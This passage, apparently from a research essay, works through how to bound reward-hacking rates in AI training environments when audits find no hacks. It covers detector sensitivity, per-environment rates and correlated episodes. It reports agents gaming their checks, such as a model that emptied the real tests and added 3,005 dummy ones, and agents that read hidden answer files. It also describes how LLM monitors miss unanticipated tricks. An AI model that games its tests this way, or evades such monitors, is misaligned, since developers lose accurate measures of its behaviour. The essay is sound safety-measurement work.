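| 70% | 97% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 99% | 830 |

The classical method needs 2,995 clean episodes for a 95% bound of 0.1%. Conservative inference needs fewer when θ is above about 56% and more when it is lower. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern for the same target and bound, and fewer than 1,000 failure-free trials are enough when θ = 0.9. A low θ can make the method more demanding than the classical one because the clean episodes must outweigh the auditor's prior doubts.

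No number of clean episodes can support a bound below the target ε, because the auditor's statement allows all of the probability θ to sit exactly at ε. Bounds only slightly above ε require many clean episodes. With θ = 0.5, reaching 95% confidence in a bound of 0.02% takes about 29,400.

A prior is also conservative only for the measure it was chosen for. The worst prior for the 0.1% bound gives an expected hack rate of 0.016% after the audit. The highest expected rate consistent with the auditor's statement is 0.019%, which comes from a different prior with its doubtful half at around 0.053%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that a prior that is cautious for one measure can be optimistic for another. The formula assumes independent episodes, so correlated ones need a different version.

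### Where θ could come from

For a safety-critical system, Zhao, Salako and colleagues would base θ on the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be sound after long use, among those that passed similar checks. They would then reduce the figure somewhat because the records may be imperfect. An environment builder could do the same with its earlier sets. Suppose it has built 20 sets with the same process, and logs from later use show a hack rate of 0.01% or less in 12 of them. That would suggest a θ of about 0.6, less an allowance for unnoticed hacks and for differences between the new set and the old ones.

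The design of the environments can also be evidence. If the policy can't write to the test files or reach the repository's version history, it can't rewrite the tests or copy an old fix. But these precautions don't prevent it from exploiting tests that accept a wrong patch. Design alone can justify a high θ only if it blocks nearly every way of cheating, as an exact check of the answer might for a simple puzzle in a sealed environment.

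Even θ = 0.5 is a strong claim for a set of 200 environments with a target of 0.01%. If the policy hacked in 2% of the episodes in one environment and never in the other 199, the rate across the set would be 0.01%. Frontier models hacked 22% of the command-line tasks when told to cheat. A team whose environments are no better than those tasks would be relying on the probing policy to almost never use the exploits available to it. That may well be true of an honest or weak policy, but the team would need evidence about the policy, since a review of the environments wouldn't help.

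Any evidence for θ must be separate from the audit. If 500 clean pilot episodes made the team more confident, it can't also count them in n. A team with no separate evidence has no basis for choosing θ and should report the classical bound.

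## Defining the counted event and allowing for missed hacks

The classical and Bayesian bounds both start from a count of zero hacks, so they depend on what the team counts as a hack and how many hacks its detector misses.

### Attempted, submitted and rewarded hacks

A policy can start a cheat and abandon it, submit a cheat that earns no reward, or submit a cheat that earns reward. "No hacks" could mean that none of these happened or only that the third didn't. Strictly, only the third is a hack, because an exploit has to earn the policy reward.

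In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted exploit-shaped actions, submitted bypasses and rewarded bypasses separately. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of 20 long programming tasks, which gave 1,300 rollouts. They then gave each rollout a suspicion score from 0 to 1 with the help of a language-model judge. A score of 0.3 or more meant an exploit-shaped action, such as probing the verifier or reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass of the verifier. Of the 1,300 rollouts, 179 (13.8%) reached the first threshold and 132 (10.2%) reached the second, but none of the 132 earned any reward.

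One of the 132 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to rewrite Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) in Rust. The verifier required at least 3,000 passing tests, so the model wrote a build script that emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. An integrity check detected this and set the reward to zero.

No rewarded hacks were observed in 1,300 rollouts, which gives an upper bound of 0.23% on how often these agents earn reward by cheating on these tasks. None of the 132 submitted bypasses was seen to get past the verifier, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on how often a bypass succeeds. The first bound depends on how often the agents try, and this varied a lot. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its rollouts and MiniMax M2.7 in none. If a policy began submitting a bypass in every episode, the 0.23% bound would no longer apply, and its rate of rewarded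 hacks could be as high as 2.2%, assuming its bypasses resembled these 132.

The same distinction applies to the audit of 200 environments. If its detector flags every attempt, the rates of attempted, submitted and rewarded hacks are all at most 0.1%. But no bypass was submitted to the verifiers, so the audit puts no limit on how often one would succeed. If the policy had instead submitted 300 bypasses and earned nothing from them, the bound on rewarded hacks would still be 0.1%. That record would look worse, but it would be better evidence about the environments, because the team would also know that a bypass of that sort works at most 1% of the time.

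The choice of event can also determine whether the count is zero. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) checked 2,912 trials of 26 engineering tasks and found an exploit attempt in 38. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, and a count of zero in 2,912 gives an upper bound of 0.10%. Eight other attempts did earn reward, and counting those gives a bound of 0.50%. In six of the eight, the model had to write a program that turns drawings into 3D designs, but its program returned stored copies of public examples. In the other two, the model submitted code for a graphics processor that kept scratch memory outside the workspace the task had declared, and it is debatable whether that counts as a hack. The 38 also exclude 11 borderline cases. A team should write down its definition before seeing the episodes, because otherwise it can persuade itself that none of them contains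 a hack.

A detector that checks only fully correct answers can also miss hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, includes cases where the agent hacked but still failed some of the visible tests. If the verifier gives partial credit, such episodes may have earned reward.

### Hacks that leave no trace

Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. Their audit detects a bypass only if it leaves evidence in the log or triggers one of the verifier's alarms, and they did not measure how many it misses. For example, an agent that fits its code to the visible tests might leave no evidence in the log and trigger no alarm.

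This caveat weakens the zero count more than the 10.2%. The judge had the verifier's output, so an alarm that blocked the agent's reward also helped the judge spot the bypass. A bypass that set off no alarm was more likely to earn reward and harder to spot. If the judge missed eight such bypasses and all eight earned reward, then 8 of 140 submitted bypasses succeeded, or 5.7%, well above the supposed upper bound of 2.2%.

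A second reading could check for missed hacks with fairly little work, because only rewarded rollouts can contain a rewarded hack. Every combination of model and agent software passed less than 30% of its attempts, so fewer than 390 of the 1,300 rollouts would need rereading.

Medical reviewers have the same problem with drug trials that report no side effects. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advise them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Trials that use checklists or active surveillance report substantially more adverse events than trials with passive methods. If a report doesn't mention side effects, it may be because nobody recorded them. Loke and colleagues still recommend the plain 3/n bound for a count of zero, which doesn't account for how thoroughly the investigators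 looked.

### Correcting for detector sensitivity

Detector sensitivity, written Se, is the probability that the detector flags a hack that occurred. If hacks occur at rate p and the detector flags each one with probability Se, an episode produces a flag with probability p × Se. A count of zero flags therefore puts the earlier bound on p × Se instead of on p, and dividing by Se gives the bound on p:

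p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/Se ≈ 3/(n × Se)

If the detector catches 60% of hacks, the bound for the 3,000 episodes rises from 0.10% to 0.17%. The episodes would have to contain five hacks on average, instead of three, for the chance of detecting none to fall to 5%.

| Detector sensitivity | Upper bound after 3,000 clean episodes | Clean episodes needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 2,995 |
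| 90% | 0.11% | about 3,300 |
| 60% | 0.17% | about 5,000 |
| 45% | 0.22% | about 6,700 |
| 10% | 1.0% | about 30,000 |

The 45% row corresponds to GPT-5.2 judging single episodes in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. With that detector, finding no hacks in 3,000 episodes gives about the same upper bound as finding none in 1,350 episodes with a detector that misses nothing.

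The formula leaves out false alarms, since a count of zero contains none. If a detector wrongly flagged even 0.5% of honest episodes, 3,000 of them would produce about 15 false alarms, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3 million. So a count of zero comes either from a detector that flags very little, which probably misses many hacks, or from a team whose reviewers dismissed some flags. In the second case the reviewers are part of the detector, and any hacks they dismiss lower Se. If the monitor flags 80% of hacks and the reviewers confirm 90% of the real ones they see, Se is 72%.

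### Measuring sensitivity on known hacks

To estimate Se, the team needs episodes that it knows to be hacks. Rereading episodes that the detector cleared is not enough, because a sample can easily contain no hacks when hacks are rare. Thaman reread 50 cleared runs and found no missed hacks, which put an upper bound of about 6% on the share of hacks among cleared runs. But if 1% of the runs had been hacks and the detector had missed all of them, a sample of 50 would still have contained none about 60% of the time. The team can collect known hacks from past incidents or plant them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) combines natural and synthetic hacks in a test set for monitors.

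Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, measured sensitivity in a small office task. An agent must match orders to delivery records, and its visible score is the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. Kezendirane labelled 60 episodes by replaying the recorded actions, and 14 contained an attempt to cheat. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of the 14 and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. It caught between 6 and 11 under other prompts and with more or less evidence. It caught fewer when it was also given a summary of what each action had changed.

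A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 4 or 13 of the 14, depending on the prompt, and the prompt that caught 13 also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole detector, including its prompt, evidence and flagging threshold, so a figure measured with one prompt doesn't apply to another.

Both models are small, and stronger ones may miss fewer hacks. According to Kezendirane, *EvilGenie* found frontier models highly effective as judges on unambiguous programming problems.

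Catching 9 of 14 known hacks gives an estimated sensitivity of 64%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 84%. Dividing by 64% raises the bound for the 3,000 episodes to 0.16%, but this treats a very rough estimate as exact. A more careful bound splits the 5% error probability between the flag rate and the sensitivity, with 2.5% for each. The flag rate is then at most 0.123% and the sensitivity at least 39%, so the hack rate is at most about 0.32%, three times the uncorrected bound. If the detector had caught 90 of 140 known hacks, the same share as before, the bound would be about 0.22%. When a detector has been tested on only a dozen or so known hacks, testing it on more may tighten the bound with less effort than running thousands of extra episodes.

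### Hacks nobody thought to look for

A sensitivity estimate applies only to the kinds of hack in the test set. Kezendirane also tried a trick that no prompt named, in which the agent adds orders nobody asked for and completes them to raise the fraction of orders completed. Gemini flagged none of 5 scripted episodes and then none of 25 new ones, even though one of the prompts defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, which includes this trick. In the first 5 episodes, Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but classed the episode as an unfinished task.

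The formula for a clean record also applies to the detector. Since the detector caught 0 of the 25 scripted episodes, its sensitivity to this trick is at most 11%, if those episodes can be treated as independent. If the sensitivity were 11%, the bound for the 3,000 episodes would be about 0.9%. If it were zero, there would be no bound, because every episode could contain the trick and the record would still be clean.

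Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 25 when it had the full log, but its explanations described things that had not happened, so the result is poor evidence that it would detect the trick elsewhere.

When the detector is imperfect, each kind of hack has its own bound, which is the uncorrected bound divided by the detector's sensitivity to that kind. To bound the total rate, the team should divide by the lowest sensitivity unless it knows the mix of hacks. Suppose the uncorrected bound is 0.10%, and the detector catches 90% of hacks that edit tests and 20% of hacks that copy answers. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an average sensitivity of 55% and a bound of 0.18%, but if the policy only copies answers, the bound should be 0.50%. A test set can't measure sensitivity to kinds of hack that its builders didn't imagine, so a published bound should list the kinds that the detector was tested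 on.

Some hacks leave no sign in the material that the detector reads. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same entity. In one run it downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. An honest run earned the same reward, and nothing in the submitted file shows where the answers came from. Zheng and colleagues report 36% accuracy for a detector that read only transcripts and 96% for one with records from the surrounding infrastructure. Accuracy also counts false alarms, so neither figure can be used as Se, but the gap suggests that the choice of logs matters a great deal. If the relevant logs aren't saved, it is hard to make up for them later, even with a better detector.

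Judges can disagree even when they read the same logs. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), four models looked for hacks in the same 2,272 trials, in which agents repaired faults in running software systems. All four scored the trials with the same thresholds as *SWE-Marathon*.

| Judge | Any suspicious behaviour | Clear exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
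| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

With either Claude model as its detector, an audit would have found at most one clear exploit, and a count of zero would have given a bound of 0.13%. With GPT-6 Astra, it would have found about 73 clear exploits. Fu and colleagues don't claim to know which detector is right, and Astra may well over-report exploits, since it flagged something suspicious in two thirds of the trials. Until somebody checks a sample of those 73 by hand, there is little reason to trust the 0.13% bound.

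The judges also refused to score some episodes. Opus 5.5 refused 696 of 3,000. Refused episodes can't be counted as clean, so they have to come out of n. If a judge refuses mainly when a log looks like a cyberattack, the refused episodes may be the most likely to contain a hack, and removing them from n won't correct for that. The team should send the refused episodes to another judge or to a person.

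## Choosing between a rate per episode and a rate per environment

Suppose again that the detector misses nothing, so the 3,000 clean episodes support an upper bound of 0.1% on the average exploit rate over all 200 environments. The rate in any one environment could be far higher, and nearly all of the 200 could contain an exploit.

### How the rates relate

Number the environments from 1 to N. The *within-environment rate* rᵢ is the probability that an episode in environment i is a hack. If every environment gets the same number of episodes, the per-episode rate p is the average of r₁ to r_N. The *exploitable fraction* f is the share of environments that contain at least one exploit. Since a policy can hack only where there is an exploit,

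p = f × r

where r, without a subscript, is the average within-environment rate among the exploitable environments.

In a set of 200 environments, a per-episode rate of 0.1% could mean that the policy hacks in 20% of episodes in one environment and never in the others, or that it hacks in 0.1% of episodes in every environment. Either way, 3,000 episodes contain three hacks on average. The team could fix the first case by deleting one environment, but in the second it would have to repair the whole set.

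Changing the policy changes p and r but not f. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard tasks, which gave an upper bound of 1.3% on each model's exploit rate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked 13.9% of the time on the same tasks, so the tasks contained exploits for all three models.

In one experiment with their planted exploits, Roth and colleagues made the file containing the answer progressively harder to find across six levels. Two of the models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every run at the easiest level, where the prompt gave the file's location, and in no run at the other five. With 30 runs per level, each model had 150 clean runs at those five levels, which gives an upper bound of 2.0% on its hack rate at those levels, even though f was 100%.

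### Which decision needs which rate

The per-episode rate determines how many hacks to expect in a training run, at least while the policy behaves as it did in the audit. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model family from Xiaomi, describes training steps with 1,568 prompts and 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 episodes per step. At a hack rate of 0.1%, each step would contain about 25 hacks.

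This calculation assumes that training uses the environments in the same proportions as the audit did. Suppose the policy hacks in 18% of episodes in one environment and nowhere else. The per-episode rate is 0.09% if that environment supplies 0.5% of the training episodes, its share in the audit, but 0.9% if it supplies 5%. Filtering can also change the rate. Xiaomi's training, for example, discards any group of 16 attempts that all pass or all fail. If such a filter removed half of the episodes but none of the hacks, the hack rate among the remaining episodes would double.

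To decide whether to keep one environment, the team needs that environment's own rate. The direct evidence is 15 clean episodes, which give an upper bound of 18%. This bound holds for all 200 environments at once, without a correction for multiple comparisons. If any environment had a rate above 18%, the chance that its 15 episodes were all clean would be below 5%, so the chance that every episode in all 200 environments was clean would also be below 5%.

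Still, a bound of 18% is too high to be very useful. At that rate, a group of 16 training attempts would contain about three hacks on average. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean episodes for one environment and 59,800 for all 200. Reading the verifier's code or trying to cheat it will probably reveal more about a single environment than a few hundred ordinary episodes would.

The exploitable fraction is the rate to use for planning repairs. If f is 10%, 20 of the 200 environments need work, however rarely the current policy hacks in them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives a sense of the effort involved. During one training run of a multi-agent system, its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, or 2.7 per repository. The problems they describe include exploits, such as a version history that exposed the correct fix, and broken tasks, such as problems with no text.

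The number of repairs needed can be higher or lower than the number of exploitable environments. One flaw in a shared component, such as a leaked version history, may affect hundreds of tasks but need only one fix. But a single environment can have several exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports 3,632 hacks across the 409 tasks that its attackers beat, about nine per task, and warns that blocking one exploit can leave others open.

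### Bounding the exploitable fraction

To get an upper bound on f, the team has to assume a minimum for how often the policy uses an exploit that is there. Suppose it hacks in at least a fraction r of episodes in every exploitable environment. The chance that 15 episodes in such an environment include at least one hack is then at least

d = 1 − (1 − r)^15

Now treat the 200 environments as a random sample from a much larger collection, of which a fraction f is exploitable. Each environment in the audit produces a hack with probability f × d, so the chance of a clean record is (1 − f × d)^200. Setting this to 5% gives

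f × (1 − (1 − r)^15) = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.49%

The 1.49% figure is close to 3/200, the rule of three applied to environments instead of episodes. Dividing 1.49% by d gives the upper bound on f.

If the team cares only about its own 200 environments, it can directly bound the number that are exploitable. If K are exploitable, the chance of observing no hacks is (1 − r)^(15K). The last column of the table gives the largest K for which that chance is at least 5%.

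| Hack rate r in an exploitable environment | Chance of a hack in 15 episodes | Upper bound on f in a larger collection | Most exploitable environments among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.9% | 1 |
| 5% | 54% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 1% | 14% | 10.6% | 19 |
| 0.5% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 39 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 99.8% | 199 |

If the policy would use any exploit in at least 10% of episodes, the audit rules out more than a few exploitable environments. If it might use one in only 0.1% of episodes, 199 of the 200 environments could be exploitable, and at slightly lower rates all 200 could be. A clean record therefore gives no upper bound on f, the fraction of environments that are exploitable, unless the team can justify a minimum for r, the rate per episode at which the policy uses an exploit where one exists.

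Ecologists have the same problem with animals that are hard to see. *When Is a Species Declining?*, on surveys of reptiles, uses the same formula for the chance of detecting a species at least once in K visits to a site where it lives. If the surveyors find the species at some sites, repeated visits let them estimate how often they miss it. Even then, the share of occupied sites can be hard to estimate. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* compares a landscape where birds occupy 50% of sites with one where they occupy 80% but are much harder to detect at some sites. With only two visits per site, the two landscapes produce nearly identical data.

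A clean audit contains no detections, so the team has to estimate r from other data. It could use how often the same policy hacked in similar environments with known exploits. But this estimate will tend to be too high, because people are more likely to notice exploits that policies use often.

### A fixed set or a sample

The 0.1% bound on the per-episode rate p is valid for the 200 audited environments even if the hacks are concentrated in a few of them, because a clean record is most likely, for a given p, when every environment has the same rate. If all 200 have a rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean record is 5.0%. If one has a rate of 20% and the others have zero, p is still 0.1%, but the chance falls to 0.8^15, or 3.5%. Concentration therefore makes the bound slightly conservative.

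This result requires the same number of episodes in every environment. Suppose the team ran 30 extra episodes in each of 50 environments, bringing the total to 4,500, and all were clean. The usual formula would give a bound of 0.067%. The correct bound would still be 0.10%, because all of the hacks might occur in the 150 environments that got no extra episodes.

When a vendor audits 200 environments and then sells 10,000 made by the same process, its claim covers the larger collection, and the audit can miss exploits concentrated in a small share of it. Suppose 1% of the collection has an exploit that the policy uses every time. The per-episode rate is then 1%, ten times the supposed bound of 0.1%, but a random sample of 200 environments has a 13% chance of containing none of the bad ones. In the worst case, all episodes from one environment have the same outcome, so the audit amounts to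 200 observations and the bound is 1.5%. The right bound for the vendor's claim is between 0.1% and 1.5%, depending on how similar the episodes from one environment are.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this distinction matters for ordinary benchmark scores by testing 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. Treating all runs as independent typically made the confidence interval half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and twice as wide for a claim about those 99. This happened because the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeated runs added little information about other problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between questions data variance and the variation between answers to the same question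 prediction variance. A claim about a fixed set of questions involves only prediction variance.

Veterinary surveys often set separate targets for the different rates. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a national plan to test 3,000 deer for a fatal brain disease, with 30 deer from each of 100 sampling units. The plan aims for 95% confidence of detecting the disease if it affects 0.1% of deer overall, 3% of units, or 10% of the deer within a unit. These percentages are the rule of three applied to 3,000 deer, 100 units and 30 deer per unit. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, which covers a disease of sheep and goats, calls such a target a design prevalence.

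The plan's overall figure of 0.1% is optimistic if the disease clusters. If 1% of units had the disease, and 10% of the animals in those units had it, 0.1% of all animals would have it, but the survey would have only about a 62% chance of finding a case.

### More environments or more episodes in each

If the team will train on exactly these 200 environments, it should test all of them. Suppose four of them are hackable in every episode, which makes the per-episode rate across the set 2%. If the team picked 100 environments at random and ran 30 episodes in each, there would be a 6% chance that it skipped all four.

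A team that samples from a larger collection can choose how to use its episodes. The table compares three ways to use 3,000 episodes, assuming that every episode is clean.

| Design | Upper bound on f if r is 10% | Upper bound on f if r is 1% | Upper bound on the rate in one tested environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 environments, 1 episode each | 1.0% | 10.0% | 95% |
| 200 environments, 15 episodes each | 1.9% | 10.6% | 18% |
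| 30 environments, 100 episodes each | 9.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% |

Spreading the episodes across many environments, with only a few in each, gives the lowest bound on f but almost no evidence about any particular environment. For rarely used exploits, it doesn't help much in bounding f either.

The comparison also ignores the cost of building or buying extra environments. If adding an environment to the audit costs as much as running 100 episodes, the lowest bound on f for a given budget comes from running about 25 episodes per environment when r is 10%, and about 114 when r is 1%.

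Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for the same trade-off when the goal is to estimate an average score. The best number of runs per problem is

R* = √(μ_w × c_p / (σ_b² × c_g))

where c_p is the cost of adding a problem, c_g is the cost of one run, μ_w is the variance between runs of the same problem, and σ_b² is the variance between problems. On their benchmark, five runs per problem would be best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. A clean audit can't supply the inputs for this formula, because every outcome is the same and the estimates of both variances are zero.

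Other advice on allocation also assumes that the survey will find something. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluations, recommends at least three rephrasings of each question and spending the rest of the budget on more questions. In ecology, *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* puts the best trade-off at an 85% to 95% chance of detecting the species at a site where it lives. *Assessing the utility of statistical adjustments for imperfect detection* cites recommendations of two or three visits when each has at least a 70% chance of detecting the species, and as many as 34 when the chance is 10%. An 85% to 95% chance of detecting an exploit that the policy uses in 10% of episodes requires about 18 to 28 episodes per environment, more than the audit's 15. If the policy uses the exploit in 1% of episodes, the same chance of detection requires about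 190 to 300.

A team that expects a clean record can instead choose the f and r it wants to rule out and calculate the audit size needed. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* does this for cattle. Its plan samples nine animals from each of 62 herds, to have 95% confidence of detecting the virus if 5% of herds have it and it affects 30% of the animals in those herds. By the same calculation, an audit of 62 environments with nine episodes each, 558 episodes in total, would very probably find a hack if 5% of the environments had an exploit that the policy used 30% of the time.

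No allocation of 3,000 episodes lowers the bound on f much below 100% for exploits that the policy uses once in 1,000 episodes. A probing policy that hacks more readily would lower it far more. If that policy used the same exploits in 10% of episodes, observing no hacks in 200 environments would reduce the bound from nearly 100% to 1.9%.

### Both kinds of rate on DeepSWE

Rajan audited the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE 1.1 in two ways, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of nine. In the first audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to pass each of 112 tasks with a wrong patch. It made one attempt per task with only the information an ordinary agent gets and another in which it could also see the tests. It succeeded on nine tasks (8.0%). In the second audit, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted in ordinary runs for the public leaderboard. Language-model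 reviewers judged 12 of them (0.9%) wrong.

The 8.0% is a lower bound on the exploitable fraction, since an attacker with more attempts might have beaten more tasks. The 0.9% is a share of passing patches, so the rate per episode is lower if the models failed some of their attempts. Dividing 0.9% by 8.0% would not give a meaningful r, because the figures come from different policies and apparently from different tasks. The leaderboard check covered the 103 tasks that Rajan had not already fixed or excluded. Since 103 is 112 minus 9, this suggests that he left out the 9 tasks the attacker had beaten.

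The leaderboard patches also give an estimate of the exploitable fraction. The 12 wrong patches came from eight tasks, so at least 7.8% of the 103 tasks accepted a wrong patch. Ordinary runs therefore showed about the same share of tasks to be exploitable as the attacker did, even though fewer than one passing patch in 100 was wrong. If none of the eight tasks are among those the attacker exploited, at least 17 of the 112 tasks (15%) are exploitable. Rajan then wrote stricter tests for the eight tasks and ran them on every passing patch from all the models on the leaderboard. The tests rejected 31 of 437 patches (7%), though nobody has reviewed 19 of those rejections.

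The count of 12 depends on a strict standard of proof. Two screening models both flagged 47 patches as wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of these, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 unresolved. Counting the unresolved cases as well would raise the share to 2.0%. Another auditing tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, but it used different models, attempts and rules, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause.

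A random sample of 50 of the 1,344 patches would probably have contained none of the 12 wrong ones. The resulting upper bound of 5.8% would have been correct for the share of wrong patches but too low for the share of exploitable tasks, which was at least 7.8%.

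## Correcting for episodes that are not independent

For a claim about a larger collection of environments, the right bound lies between 0.1% and 1.5%. The lower figure assumes that episodes are independent. At a per-episode rate of 0.1%, an audit of this size would find no reward hacks 5% of the time if the episodes were independent, but 82% of the time if all 15 episodes from each environment had the same outcome.

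Any positive correlation raises the chance of a zero count, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A bound that ignores the correlation is therefore too low.

### How episodes come to resemble one another

Episodes from the same environment face the same exploits, if any exist. Different environments can also share exploits if the builders reuse a *verifier template*, which is grading code shared by many environments. If ten templates grade all 200 environments, a flaw in one template could affect 300 episodes.

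All 3,000 episodes also come from one checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. The bound applies only to that checkpoint, which training will soon replace. Running more episodes with it can't show how often a different checkpoint would hack.

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. If nothing else varies, running an environment twice with the same seed produces the same episode twice. An audit that ran each environment three times on each of only five seeds would have 1,000 distinct episodes and a bound of 0.30%. Sharing random numbers between checkpoints, as the methods in *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) do, makes the checkpoints return identical responses more often, although each checkpoint's own output distribution stays the same.

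Memory can also make episodes dependent. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer in a hidden file and the earlier games still in memory. The models often played several games before first using the file, but after that they almost always used it again. Each model played 20 such runs, and the resulting 200 games carry far less information than 200 independent ones. Clearing the memory after every game would remove this dependence, but it would also leave only first games, in which hacks were less common. If training will keep the memory, the audit should keep it too and count runs instead of games.

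Agents that can send each other messages or write to the same files are linked in a similar way, since one agent that finds an exploit can pass it on. Kaur counts an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the previous replies, as having run one trial, and a second trial has to start fresh with no shared state. This rule for human attackers seems right here too, which would make a group of communicating agents one trial.

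Differences between environments weaken the 0.1% bound only if the claim covers a larger collection than the 200 audited environments. Memory, repeated seeds and communication weaken it in either case. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured how much dependence remains once differences between tasks are removed. In five separate sessions, a small Llama model attempted 500 maths problems 256 times each, and the remaining correlation was only 0.0007. So repeated attempts from a fresh start are probably close to independent within one environment.

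### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same environment. It is 0 if every environment has the same hack rate, and 1 if all episodes from an environment have the same outcome. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it equivalently as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. When hacks are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second episode from an environment is a hack, given that the first one was.

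Correlation makes the number of hacks vary more from one audit to another. With m episodes in an environment, each episode contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the count. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The total is

mp(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor is the *design effect*, which Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, such as households. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

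effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the running audit, m is 15. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 8, so the 3,000 episodes count as 375 independent ones and the bound is 0.8%. If ρ is 1, the design effect is 15, so they count as 200 and the bound is 1.5%.

Clustering raises this bound by a larger factor than it widens an ordinary confidence interval. The width of an ordinary interval grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 8 makes it 2.8 times as wide. When no hacks are observed, the bound is about 3/n, and the same design effect divides the effective n by 8, which makes the bound 8 times as high.

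Running more episodes in the same environments can't undo this. Bay and Yearick show that the effective number of episodes per environment never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, that limit is two, and the audit's 15 episodes per environment are already equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Running 1,000 episodes in each of the 200 environments would lower the bound only from 0.80% to 0.75%.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people in their answers, ran each prompt 20 times and measured a correlation of 0.258. Its design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 runs carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

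### The beta-binomial bound

Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic, because the design effect only describes variances. She recommends the *beta-binomial* model, in which each environment has its own hack rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and episodes are independent given that rate. The Beta distribution here describes how environments differ, whereas in the earlier Bayesian calculations it described the auditor's beliefs.

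The average hack rate p is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). If ρ is 0.5, then a + b = 1, so a = p and b = 1 − p. The first episode in an environment is a hack with probability p. If it is clean, the environment probably has a low rate, and the chance that the second episode is a hack falls to p/2. After two clean episodes the chance is p/3, and so on. The chance that all 15 are clean is therefore

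(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/15)

For small p this is about 1 − 3.32p, where 3.32 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15. The probability that all 200 environments are clean is about (1 − 3.32p)^200. Setting this to 5% gives p = 0.45%, a little over half the design-effect bound.

The two methods differ because a clean record depends on how many environments contain hacks, not on how many hacks each one contains. An audit has about a 5% chance of being clean when the expected number of environments with a hack is three. If these environments contain g hacks each on average, the bound is about 3g/n. In this beta-binomial model, g is 4.5.

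Using the design effect amounts to setting g to 8, the average number of hacks in the same environment as a randomly chosen hack, counting that hack itself. A randomly chosen hack is more likely to come from an environment with many hacks, so this average is at least as high as the average over hacked environments. For rare hacks, the design effect therefore gives a bound that is about right or too high.

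| Intraclass correlation ρ | Bound from the design effect | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.80% | 0.45% |
| 0.9 | 1.35% | 1.11% |
| 1 | 1.49% | 1.49% |

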